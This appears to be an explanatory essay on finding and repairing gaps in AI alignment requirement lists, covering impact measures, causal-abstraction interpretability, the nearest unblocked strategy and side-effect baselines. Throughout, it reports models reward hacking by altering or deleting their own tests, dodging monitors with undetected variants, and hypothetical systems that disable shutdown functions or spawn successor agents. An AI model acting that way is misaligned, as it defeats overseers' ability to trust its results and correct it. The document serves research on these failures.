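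The condition must also be one that could be false. When the teacher is struggling with the triangles, Kappa offers him a lemma that nobody could refute: if we remove the triangles in such a way that the total does not change, then the total does not change. The teacher rejects it in favor of his own version, that there is an order of removing the triangles which leaves the total unchanged, because that claim could be false.

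Sometimes nobody has noticed the step that fails. In a summary quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, Lakatos allowed for a "guilty lemma" that had stayed hidden until the counterexample exposed it. He credited the mathematician Seidel with discovering the whole method in the 1840s, when Seidel examined another of Cauchy's proofs. Cauchy had argued that if a sequence of continuous functions converges to a limit, the limit is continuous too. His proof was roughly that a function far enough along the sequence is close to the limit, and since that function has no jumps, the limit has none either.

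The functions x, x², x³ and so on are a counterexample. All are continuous between 0 and 1, but their limit is 0 everywhere below 1 and then jumps to 1. The hidden assumption is in the words "far enough along". At x = 0.9 we have to go to the 44th power to get within 0.01 of the limit, at x = 0.99 to the 459th, and the power needed grows without bound as x gets closer to 1. No function in the sequence is close to the limit everywhere. The proof works if, for any degree of closeness we choose, some function in the sequence is that close to the limit everywhere. Mathematicians now call this condition uniform convergence and use it far beyond this theorem.

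A list of requirements for an AI system seldom comes with a proof, so someone has to write one before looking for the step that fails. A rough proof of a few sentences is often enough.

### Starting with proposals that do nothing

Degenerate proposals are worth trying first because they take minutes to construct and are already about as simple as they can be. People also rarely dispute the verdict on them, whereas they may argue for months about whether a sophisticated agent is manipulative.

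Lists that consist mostly of prohibitions are especially vulnerable, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. Soares and colleagues' list for the shutdown button avoids this problem because its fifth requirement requires the agent to pursue its ordinary goal when the button has not been pressed. An agent that switches itself off as soon as anyone starts it arguably satisfies the other four requirements, so the list would have allowed it if the fifth had been left out as too obvious to write down.

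None of Turner's sixteen requirements for impact measures serves this purpose. The critic who had asked Turner about AlphaGo noticed the gap and designed a penalty to exploit it.

### The constant penalty

Suppose the agent's utility can never be more than 1, and doing nothing yields 0. The penalty is 0 for doing nothing and 2 for every other policy. Acting therefore scores at most 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than the 0 for doing nothing, so the agent provably never acts.

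The critic said that this penalty satisfies everything on the list except the requirement to be a natural kind, though he admitted that a couple of the others were arguable. Going through all sixteen gives roughly this result:

| Requirement | Does the constant penalty meet it? |
|---|---|
| Value-, representation- and environment-agnostic | Yes. It depends only on whether the agent acts. |
| Goal-agnostic | Arguably. It works with any goal whose utility has a ceiling, but the trade-off is not smooth. |
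| Scope- and irreversibility-sensitive | Not literally, since every action costs the same. But the agent never chooses a larger or less reversible effect. |
| Robust | Yes. It penalises all actions, including all impactful ones. |
| No offsetting; no clinginess or scapegoating | Yes. Undoing effects, policing people and using them are all actions. |
| Dynamically consistent | Yes. Building a successor is an action too. |
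| Corrigible; shutdown-safe | Yes. The agent does not resist, and it has no plan for anyone to interrupt. |
| Knowably low impact | Yes. The proof takes one line. |
| Plausibly efficient | Yes. It is trivial to compute. |
| Apparently rational | Doubtful. The agent has a coherent reason to stay still, but the number 2 looks like a hack. |
| Natural kind | No. |

The critic also proposed fixing the lack of smoothness by setting the penalty to 2 plus any impact penalty one prefers. If that second penalty is sensitive to scope and irreversibility, the sum is too, and the agent still never acts.

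Turner correctly replied that the constant penalty does not satisfy the list, as the critic himself had said. Strictly speaking, then, the constant penalty is not a counterexample to the list's sufficiency, but another requirement is still needed.

One problem is that Turner had called being a natural kind subjective. If this is the only requirement that excludes a useless measure, then whether the list excludes that measure depends on who is judging. The other problem is that the requirement excludes the constant penalty for the wrong reason. The penalty is inelegant, but people would reject it because the agent does nothing. An elegant measure could have the same result. For example, "any difference from what would have happened without the agent" is a very crisp concept, but if we penalised it heavily enough, no goal would be worth pursuing.

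Turner could answer that designers would simply reduce the weight λ on that measure until the agent did something. This is a fair answer, and it helps to show what is wrong with the constant penalty. With weight λ, every action costs 2λ. If the best available plan is worth more than that, the agent carries it out however much damage it does. If not, the agent does nothing. No choice of λ makes it do the job gently. (The patched version is better in this respect, since at a low weight it behaves much like the penalty inside it.)

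There is little left to simplify. The number 2 matters only because it is larger than 1, and the example contains no theory of what impact is. That suggests looking for the gap in the part of the argument that comes after impact. For an impact measure, the argument from list to goal runs roughly as follows:

- The measure penalises every impactful action.
- An agent that uses the measure therefore prefers plans with low impact.
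- People can therefore give the agent tasks and have them done without a disaster.

The last step does not follow, since the agent may prefer to have no plan. To make it follow, we need to add that, for the tasks people care about, some useful low-impact plan scores better than doing nothing. The missing requirement is that, for a wide range of tasks, there must be a weight at which the agent completes the task with little impact.

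The critic suggested a less specific requirement, that the AI should be able to do things, which would exclude the constant penalty at the original weight. But with λ reduced to 0.1, the agent does many things without regard for impact, so someone could say that the measure meets the new requirement at one weight and the safety requirements at another. Requiring usefulness and low impact at the same weight rules out that argument.

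The wording should also allow a measure to block dangerous methods. The critic suspected that attainable utility preservation, the measure Turner favoured, might also leave an agent unable to do anything. Turner answered that nobody had yet named a goal that an agent using it could not pursue in a low-impact way. The measure ruled out certain ways of reaching a goal, but a measure fails to be useful only when it leaves no other way to reach the goal. Later in the discussion, Turner accepted that one could add a requirement that the agent be able to do reasonable things.

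### Any network, any algorithm

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its answers. One popular standard for success is causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers run the network on two inputs. In the first, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". In the second, the left pair doesn't match. They take the part of the network's state that supposedly records whether the left pair matches, and copy it from the second run into the first. In the algorithm,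 the same change would mean that neither pair matches, so the answer should become "yes". The network passes if its answer changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Networks rarely store a variable in its own group of neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function φ that re-expresses the network's state in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates, then apply φ⁻¹ to get back to a state that the network can continue from. They train φ to maximize the accuracy. They usually restrict φ to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

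So the list of requirements for the claim "this network implements this algorithm" has essentially one entry, which is that some alignment map makes every swap come out right. One degenerate case is easy to find. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit in a network counts as an interpretation of itself, which is true but not very useful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more damaging one. They proved that if φ can be any invertible function, practically any network passes the test for practically any algorithm. The proof makes five assumptions:

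- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

Intuitively, the result holds because φ can compute the algorithm itself. Since the internal state identifies the input, φ can recover the input, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, and put it in the coordinates that researchers are going to swap. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can compute the answer that the algorithm would now give and map to an internal state that makes the network produce it. Every swap then gives the output that the algorithm predicts, whatever the network was doing before.

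Such a map might exist in theory but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some maps on untrained networks, whose weights were random. On the task with two pairs, their most complex map was over 80% accurate. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With untrained models of every size they tried, the accuracy was 100%. The two smallest models cannot do this task even after training.

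The theorem assumes a network that gives the right answers. It does not cover these untrained networks, so the experiments make the problem look worse than the proof alone does. But no kind of map succeeded with a third algorithm for the two-pairs task, which copies the first object and works out the rest later, and results stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspected that the map was too small for this algorithm.

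*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but is inclined to keep the definition, even though a random network then counts as implementing the algorithm. It compares the result to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who tried to show that simple theories of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a program. On its view, implementation requires only a suitable map, which lets someone who knows it control the network through the algorithm's variables. But such a map may not provide a good explanation, particularly one that predicts what the network will do with new inputs.

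This reply is consistent and has an independent reason, so it isn't monster-barring, but it changes what the list is for. Someone who only wants to control the network on a fixed set of inputs can keep the list as it is. Most people who ask what algorithm a network implements want to know how it will behave when nobody is swapping anything, and perhaps whether it is safe. For them, an untrained network that passes the test is a genuine counterexample, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* agrees that they need stricter limits on the map.

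### Which step fails in the interpretability case

The argument from the test to this more ambitious goal has three steps. First, swapping certain coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Second, those coordinates therefore carry the algorithm's variable. Third, the network therefore computes that variable and uses it to reach its answer. The last inference fails for an untrained network, because the map computed the variable rather than the network.

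The obvious repair is to limit the map. If φ must be linear, it cannot hold a lookup table, and the theorem no longer applies. The experiments give this some support. On the names task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model improved at the task. The most complex maps were nearly perfect from the beginning of training.

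Sutter and colleagues did not think this settled the matter. Some networks may encode information in ways that no linear map can recover, and a rule that allows only linear maps would miss them, but without the rule the test is uninformative. They found no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow, and advised researchers to decide case by case.

Another possible repair is to require the map to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A lookup table would fail the same test. This repair fits the goal of predicting behaviour better than a ban on complex maps does, but it depends on choosing the right new inputs. The same kind of map had done well on held-out sentences that drew on the same names as the training sentences.

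*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the problem by not training a map to raise the score, so the map cannot learn the task. It builds a smaller network by replacing parts of the original, keeps some of the original activations, and makes its swaps directly on those. However, the method can only find variables that those activations already display.

All three repairs exclude the untrained networks, at least as tested, so we cannot choose between them using that counterexample alone. A simpler counterexample is more informative. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary English language model and adds a single neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original. The paper then considers the absurd hypothesis that the model uses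 the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

Here is an example, with made-up numbers, of how this hypothesis can pass. Suppose that the extra neuron is at −2 for "the man" and +2 for "the woman", and that the model chooses the verb using a separate direction in its internal state, where −1 means singular and +1 means plural. Both subjects are singular, so the two sentences are at (−2, −1) and (2, −1). We then rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that one of them runs diagonally between gender and number, and copy that coordinate from the woman's sentence to the man's. The sentences differ by 4 in gender and 0 in number, but a move along the diagonal has to change both by the same amount. The man's sentence therefore moves by 2 in each and ends at (0, 1), which is plural, so the model writes "are".

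The map here is only a rotation, a simple map of the kind researchers normally use. The swap works because the rotation connects a neuron that the model never uses to a direction that it does use. Limiting the map's complexity therefore addresses only one way in which the argument can fail. The argument also needs a requirement on the network, that the swap must change the output by a route the network uses when nobody intervenes. This turns the failed inference into a requirement, which both the lookup table and the extra neuron violate.

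Researchers can at least partly check whether a network really uses the variable without first knowing the answer, so this requirement differs from a Perfect Definition, though it may seem close to one. If a network relies on some part of its internal state, deleting that part should make it perform worse. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they had apparently found the variable that records whether to carry a one. Swapping its value could turn 27 + 64 = 91 into 81, as the usual carrying method predicts. When they deleted the two dimensions picked out by the map, the model still got 98.8% right, compared with an average of 99.12% when they deleted two dimensions at random.

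That is strong evidence that the model doesn't depend on those dimensions for addition. But language models can sometimes compensate for a removed part, so a harmless deletion doesn't prove that a proposed interpretation violates the requirement. We also can't use this test on the hypothesis about gender and verbs, because the model never does that task and so has no performance to lose.

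## Testing whether the new requirement removes a cause or only one instance

A new requirement should reject the counterexample that prompted it and still accept any proposal known to be good. This needs checking because people get it wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined programming tasks used to train AI models. A model earns reward when its code passes a set of tests, but some of the tests let wrong code through. The repair was to add a test that correct code should pass and the wrong code should fail. A language model acting as judge reported that seven faulty tasks had been repaired, but running the new tests showed that only one had.

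A requirement can pass this check and still be too narrow if it excludes the one bad proposal somebody thought of but admits many others like it. The best-known account of how this happens is about AI systems that find ways around a penalty, but much of it also applies to lists of desiderata.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, described the problem in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia of mathematics and alignment.) He imagined programmers who give an AI system the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. The programmers make it more capable, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the system does that. The story continues like this:

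| What the programmers penalise | What the system plans next |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| Giving them any drug on the prohibited list | Inventing a drug that isn't on the list |
| Forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Any machine doing so | Paying humans to do it |
| Anyone drugging people against their will | Advertising heroin, so that people take it voluntarily |
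| Persuading people to use drugs | Taking out the rubbish again |

All now seems well, and the system keeps getting more capable until the programmers can no longer change its goal against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, which involves neither drugs nor persuasion.

In each round, the system picks the highest-scoring plan, and the penalty lowers that plan's score. The next-best plan usually resembles the penalized one because both scored well for the same reason. Yudkowsky called the next-best plan the nearest unblocked strategy.

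He argued that we should expect the problem to keep coming back under three conditions:

- The system searches for whatever scores well by some criterion.
- The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described every option close to the forbidden one.
- The system has no complete specification of what people value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, so we can check whether forbidding one move leaves an equivalent move available. Suppose we forbid a program to play in the centre. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each remaining square on two. No other square is equivalent to the centre, so one prohibition is enough.

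Chess is far too big to check in this way, but it avoids the pattern because a chess program can have an exact test of which final positions are wins, so nobody has to keep correcting its definition of success. A bad enough program could still show the pattern. If it kept making bad queen moves to the right edge of the board and we forbade them, it might start making bad queen moves to the left edge instead.

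The happiness story meets all three conditions. Many chemicals and tricks do roughly what heroin does, and people have no short way to describe what is wrong with them all. Arbital compares this with "poisonous", a single word for us that would take an enormously complicated description in terms of molecules. "Make people happy, but not in a bad way" seems like a simple instruction only because we already know which ways are bad. Yudkowsky advised letting a system choose only from kinds of plan that people have approved, rather than from every conceivable plan that isn't on a blacklist.

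### Counting the patches

The kind of repair matters a lot, as a small model with made-up numbers illustrates. In the model, an agent always takes the highest-scoring strategy. Fifty bad strategies have scores from 90 to 100, and the best good strategy scores 80.

If each patch blocks one bad strategy, the agent behaves well only after 50 patches. After 49, it still uses a bad strategy, and its score has fallen only from 100 to 90. Someone who judged progress by the agent's behaviour would see no progress until the last patch. If each patch blocks five strategies, 10 patches are enough.

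Now suppose the agent becomes more capable and can consider ten times as many strategies. Of these, 500 are bad, with scores in the same range as before, and the best good one still scores 80. Blocking the bad ones now takes 500 narrow patches or 100 wider ones. Programmers who had finished the first set of patches and seen the agent behave well would have 450 bad strategies left to block.

This assumes that a wider patch just lists five strategies. If it names a property they share, it may also cover new strategies with that property. Suppose the 50 bad strategies fall into ten groups of five, each with its own property. If each group grows to 50 strategies, the original ten patches still work.

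The programmers could also ask why the bad strategies score so well. Perhaps all of them gain 30 points by acting directly on people's brains, which the scoring rule counts as happiness. If the programmers change the rule to stop counting this, the bad strategies' scores fall to between 60 and 70, and the agent chooses the good strategy, which scores 80.

| Repair | 50 bad strategies | 500 bad strategies |
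|---|---|---|
| Patches that block one strategy each | 50 patches | 500 patches |
| Patches that list five strategies each | 10 patches | 100 patches |
| A change that removes the shared source of points | 1 change | the same change |

The change to the rule works only if it makes the good strategy score higher than the bad ones. If the good strategy also gets 30 of its points from acting on people's brains, it drops to 50 and the agent still does something bad. The change must also cover practically all of the bad strategies. If 1% of the 500 bad strategies earn their points in some other way, five still score at least 90, and the agent takes one of them because it picks the highest score. Removing the other 99% would be a huge improvement if the agent chose at random.

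### Blocked exploits in training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error and strengthens whatever earns reward, so it is the kind of search Yudkowsky had in mind. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, measured what happened after they penalised one such exploit. They trained a language model on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model returned both its answer and the test used to check that answer, so it could cheat by altering the test. Without a penalty, it learned to substitute a test that always passes, and did so in most of its attempts. The researchers then penalised that cheat, which their monitor always caught.

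The model stopped using it completely. Instead, in about 26% of its attempts, it deleted the part of the test that checked whether the answer used each number only once, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. The size of the penalty made little difference. Ward and colleagues pointed out that a developer who relied on the monitor might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

Both cheats work because the model supplies the test that grades it. Training on a test that the model couldn't alter would remove the cause. The researchers had such a test but used it only to measure the results, because they wanted to imitate the common situation in which developers have no perfect test to train on. They also chose settings in which penalties fail, so the experiment shows that this kind of replacement happens, but not how often.

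*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer sequence of patches. The researchers rewarded a model for the results of its strategies under simulated versions of real regulations, such as those on airline tickets and drug patents. Whenever the model found a loophole, another model wrote a rule against it, and the next prompt included that rule. Five of these simulations ran for 100 rounds, and the model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. In the drug patent and credit card simulations, later strategies complied with the wording of the new rules but used the same mechanism as before. In separate runs, making the penalties for bad outcomes 20 times larger delayed the first loophole, but the model still found most of the loopholes that regulators had closed in real life.

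This evidence is weaker, because a language model simulated the consequences and judged which strategies were loopholes. The patches also seem to have had some effect, since the highest scores mostly came early and the pass rate was zero in the final round of four of the five long simulations.

Human institutions can also close one loophole and leave others open. A 2003 US law limited makers of brand-name drugs to one automatic 30-month delay against each application to sell a generic version. Brand-name makers could also delay competition by paying a generic manufacturer to settle a patent dispute and stay out of the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust scrutiny in 2013. A third method is to move patients to a slightly altered version of the drug, and bills against it had still not become law in 2026. The model in Liu and colleagues' simulation found these loopholes in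 roughly the same order.

### How far the comparison with research holds

Adding a requirement to a list resembles adding a penalty to a goal, except that researchers do the searching, and they are looking for proposals that pass. Two of Yudkowsky's conditions clearly apply here too. There are too many possible designs to enumerate, and nobody has a complete definition of an acceptable one, which is why researchers need the list.

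Researchers search for proposals differently from the system in the happiness story, which gains something when a bad plan escapes the penalties. They usually want an acceptable proposal and understand what the list is for, so they drop a bad one when they notice that it is bad. They also try only a handful of ideas, while a training run may try millions. A narrow requirement is therefore less dangerous in a list that people read sensibly than in a reward function.

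Researchers usually take the last proposal and change the part that failed, so the next one often has the same flaw. For instance, proposals for eliciting latent knowledge repeatedly ran into the same counterexample. A comment on Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes this as a general feature of theoretical work, where a hard problem seems to offer many lines of attack but each has at least one part that doesn't quite work. The commenter thought that people generally can't get past such a problem until they understand it.

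The comparison is much closer when someone is deliberately looking for bad proposals that pass. That is the Breaker's job, and when a new requirement excludes a counterexample, the Breaker will naturally try the smallest change that gets it back in. The same is true if developers turn the list into a training objective.

### Signs that a repair is superficial

The easiest sign to spot that a new requirement removes only one instance is that it describes that instance. Suppose someone responds to the constant penalty, which stops an agent from ever acting, by requiring that an impact measure not give every action the same penalty. A critic can then add 2 to an ordinary impact penalty. This patched measure meets the new requirement because its penalties differ between actions, but the agent still never acts. A requirement that the agent be able to do useful low-impact work would rule out any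 measure that makes such work impossible, whatever its formula.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that some models being trained to repair or write software found finished solutions in the project's version history, in leftover build files or in a duplicate source directory. The developers removed all of these. Each removal deals with only one place, but the underlying requirement is that the model must have no access to a copy of the solution, which also covers places nobody has thought of yet. Someone still has to find the copies, so the list of known places remains useful as a checklist.

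Another sign that a requirement removes only one instance is that the next counterexample works by the same mechanism. People can make any two failures look alike by describing them vaguely enough, since every reward hack "earns reward without doing the task". A stricter check is whether one change would remove both failures. In the arithmetic puzzles, preventing the model from altering the test would stop both cheats.

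*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where fixing one exploit did not prevent a later one. Agents were learning to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders found that they could pick up a wall and run away with it for ever, so the researchers enclosed the playing area and penalised agents for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, which worked because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground. That flaw is unrelated to the enclosure, so the new exploit doesn't show that the earlier repair was superficial, although it does suggest that the simulator had more flaws to find.

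The failure may also return under a more capable search, and developers can test for this. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes an AI agent used only to look for exploits in the environments where the model would train. The agent tried known exploits and searched for new ones, and it found many that had never appeared in training. The developers repeatedly fixed these and reran the agent until it found no more. This is good evidence about the exploits this agent could find, but weaker evidence about those a more capable agent could find. Arbital warns that anything developers had to patch until it worked is likely to break in a much more capable system.

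A small repair can still remove the cause of a failure. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that was learning to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and earned reward for each screen that looked new. It soon stopped exploring and stayed in the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing slightly different pictures. A penalty for looking at flowers would have left the agent earning reward from the water. The developer instead changed one number, raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new. The animations no longer earned reward, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

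### What a recurring failure shows

Repeated failures to repair a requirement do not always mean that the requirement was unreasonable, as an example from Arbital shows. Programmers want an AI system to have a shutdown button, so they write a shutdown function, but the system deletes it. When they penalise deleting the function or stopping it from working, the system writes another function that restarts the system after the shutdown. When they penalise running after a shutdown, the system builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is off.

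Each time, the cause is the system's incentive to keep something working towards its goal, and penalizing a particular action doesn't remove that incentive. It is still reasonable to want a system that shuts down, but the list also needs a requirement about the system's reasons. Soares and colleagues require that the agent have no reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, which covers more than any list of forbidden actions.

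Sometimes the whole approach is wrong, and no additional requirement will rescue it. Arbital takes an example from the history of AI. Researchers once tried to represent everyday reasoning with logical rules such as these:

- If the alarm sounds, there is a burglar.
- If there is an earthquake, the alarm sounds.
- If the alarm sounds and there is an earthquake, there is no burglar.

On the night of an earthquake, the rules imply both that there is a burglar and that there isn't. Researchers devised more and more intricate logics to handle such exceptions, but the special cases kept multiplying. Causal models, which represent what causes what and how probable it is, need no special cases, so it was reasonable to demand that a program reason sensibly about alarms. Suppose burglars come on one night in 100 and earthquakes on one night in 1,000, independently, and the alarm sounds whenever either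 happens. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglar is about 91%. If we then learn that there was also an earthquake, it falls back to 1%.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, drew a similar conclusion about the happiness story. In a comment on Arbital, he said he took such problems as reasons to reject the whole approach of building a system to pursue an explicitly defined goal. He thought a design that maximises something and uses makeshift penalties to rule out a few bad solutions looked doomed, and he expected reasonable people not to try to fix it. Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano might disagree about whether advanced systems will search for a maximum over a rich set of options. Yudkowsky expected these systems to do so, even if their designers had intended them to act only on human approval.

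To choose between these diagnoses, it helps to try writing a requirement that rules out what the failures have in common. If some version of the design could satisfy that requirement, the list was probably missing it. If the design could satisfy it only by no longer maximising what it maximises now, the criterion is wrong. Neither result is a reason to delete the original demand.

### Learning from the patches

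A machine might be able to work out what a series of patches has in common, as the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. In his example, a cleaning robot in a hurry breaks a white vase, so its designers tell it not to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one. The designers could keep adding colours indefinitely, but the robot could also treat the patches as examples and infer that it should not break any vases.

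Armstrong hoped that a system given patches such as "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk" might work out for itself that it should not imprison small children. He left open whether any set of examples would be rich enough for that.

One commenter on the post saw reason for optimism because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the rule we want is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button being pressed" is simpler than any account of what they meant to reward, and it fits the data just as well. Armstrong had worried that a system might learn to manipulate the human. He later told the commenter who had raised the reward button that he agreed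 and no longer really stood by his old post. The commenter asked which of the post's ideas he had given up, but got no answer in the thread.

Another objection was that the patches in the example are unrealistically specific. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things, and designers who know their system well can write a fairly general patch from the start. The objection is fair, but it relies on the child already knowing what grandfathers care about. According to Arbital, labelled examples probably couldn't supply such knowledge, because what people value varies in too many independent ways for any set of examples to cover.

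The experiments by Ward and colleagues give some support to Armstrong's idea, at least for closely related forms of cheating. In one, a small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for padding its answer with "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". A monitor caught the first three words but missed "indeed". When the researchers penalised the words it caught, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. They then let flagged answers change only a set of added parameters, which they deleted after training. Deleting them suppressed the undetected forms of cheating as well as the detected ones, in this and five similar environments.

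The model had therefore learned something more general from the cheats the monitor could detect, and the researchers could then remove it. But they say that their method fails if what the model learns from those cheats doesn't carry over to the cheats the monitor misses. This result falls far short of a system that could learn from a rule about bleach not to imprison children.

People who repair lists can use the same idea without training anything. Someone who has ten counterexamples can write a requirement based on seven of them and then check whether it excludes the other three. If it doesn't, the requirement probably describes the seven cases rather than their cause.

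## A repair that went too far: forbidding an agent to undo its effects

A new requirement can also be so broad that it excludes behaviour people want. This happened with one of Turner's sixteen requirements for impact measures, that a measure should give an agent no reason to cancel its effects artificially. He added it because of a convincing counterexample, and within months researchers had a formula that met it. Then one of the people who came up with the counterexample noticed that the formula also removed an agent's reason to close a door behind it.

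### Three baselines

For a measure that uses a baseline, impact is the distance between the current state of the world and the baseline state. Three baselines are common:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything up to its last action, and then done nothing instead of that action.

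The starting state is the easiest baseline to know, but it makes the agent responsible for every change, including the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, gave the example of a person eating sushi. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the food away. They later called this interference. The inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, avoids this because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. However, someone has to simulate that world.

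### The vase on the conveyor belt

The same paper gives a counterexample involving the inaction baseline, in which an agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so saving it counts as impact. After collecting its reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

Suppose, for illustration, that the task lasts ten steps, the agent gets a single reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt in step 1, and λ, the weight on impact, is 1. The vase is always on the belt, off the belt or broken, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step in which the vase's state differs from the baseline. If the agent puts the vase back, it does so in step 2, at a spot from which the vase will fall at the same time as in the baseline.

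| Plan | Penalty (inaction) | Score (inaction) | Penalty (stepwise) | Score (stepwise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save the vase and keep it off the belt | 10 | 40 | 1 | 49 |
| Save the vase and put it back | 1 | 49 | 2 | 48 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized in every step for a vase that would have broken by now if the agent had done nothing, so it does better to put the vase back on the belt. Under the stepwise baseline, taking the vase off the belt incurs a penalty of 1, because doing nothing in that step would have left it there. After that, doing nothing keeps the vase safe, so leaving it off the belt adds no penalty and putting it back adds another 1.

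The size of the weight λ doesn't change which action scores higher, as long as it is positive. Under the inaction baseline, keeping the vase safe scores 50 − 10λ and putting it back scores 50 − λ, so putting it back is better. Under the stepwise baseline, keeping it safe scores 50 − λ and putting it back scores 50 − 2λ, so keeping it safe is better.

Krakovna and colleagues at first blamed the distance rather than the baseline. Many distances are symmetric, so they penalize preventing a breakage as much as causing one. Their own measure, relative reachability, counts only states that have become harder to reach. An agent that has saved a vase can still break it, so saving it brings no penalty for the agent to cancel.

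But this works only if the measure ignores time. A version that counts delay might multiply the value of a reachable state by 0.99 for each step needed to reach it. If the vase is already broken in the baseline, and the agent would need three steps to break it, the broken-vase state is worth 1 from the baseline and 0.99³ ≈ 0.97 from the actual world. This small difference gives the agent a reason to put the vase back.

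### How "no offsetting" joined the list

Turner put "no offsetting" on his list in 2018, with the vase as his example. He described offsetting as artificially making the world more like it was or would have been. He did not define "artificially", and defining it is most of the difficulty.

Turner said he was unsure about offsets that an agent arranges in advance. Suppose the agent builds a device that, at the press of a button, saves the vase and then puts it back. The agent gets its reward without taking a further action to undo anything. Other people had suggested a cancer cure that also kills the patient when the cancer would have. Turner was not sure that this cure counted as offsetting, because he doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the later effects of a single action.

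Turner saw problems with both a strict rule and a lenient one. Under a strict rule that penalised each movement of a self-driving car separately from the rest of the plan, an agent might be unable to build a car to take Bob to work. A lenient rule that let agents arrange any offset in advance would allow them to do everything the requirement was supposed to prevent, with some extra preparation. Turner thought it might be possible to limit the amount of such offsetting without defining it, and asked readers for examples. He later added that he weakly suspected he had worked it out.

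*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, partly to stop an agent from rescuing a vase and then disposing of it. Helpfully, the baseline also penalizes an action at most once and never penalizes doing nothing. But it is stricter than Turner's wording, because it removes the agent's incentive to undo its earlier actions even when there is nothing artificial about undoing them.

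### The gridworld experiments

In a revision of their paper, retitled *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. They combined each baseline with three ways of measuring distance: relative reachability, attainable utility, and unreachability, which depends only on whether the agent can still reach the baseline state.

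They also varied whether delay counted and whether the penalty covered every change or only losses. The agent learned by trial and error for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 of them without random exploration. For each combination, they tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that worked best. They scored the agent's behaviour on a scale from 0 (undesired) to 1 (desired) and averaged the scores over 20 runs. The agent had no access to these scores.

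| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt | All measures worked |
| Inaction | All measures worked | With five of the eight measures tested, the agent put the vase back; one gave unclear results |
| Stepwise inaction | All measures worked | All measures worked |

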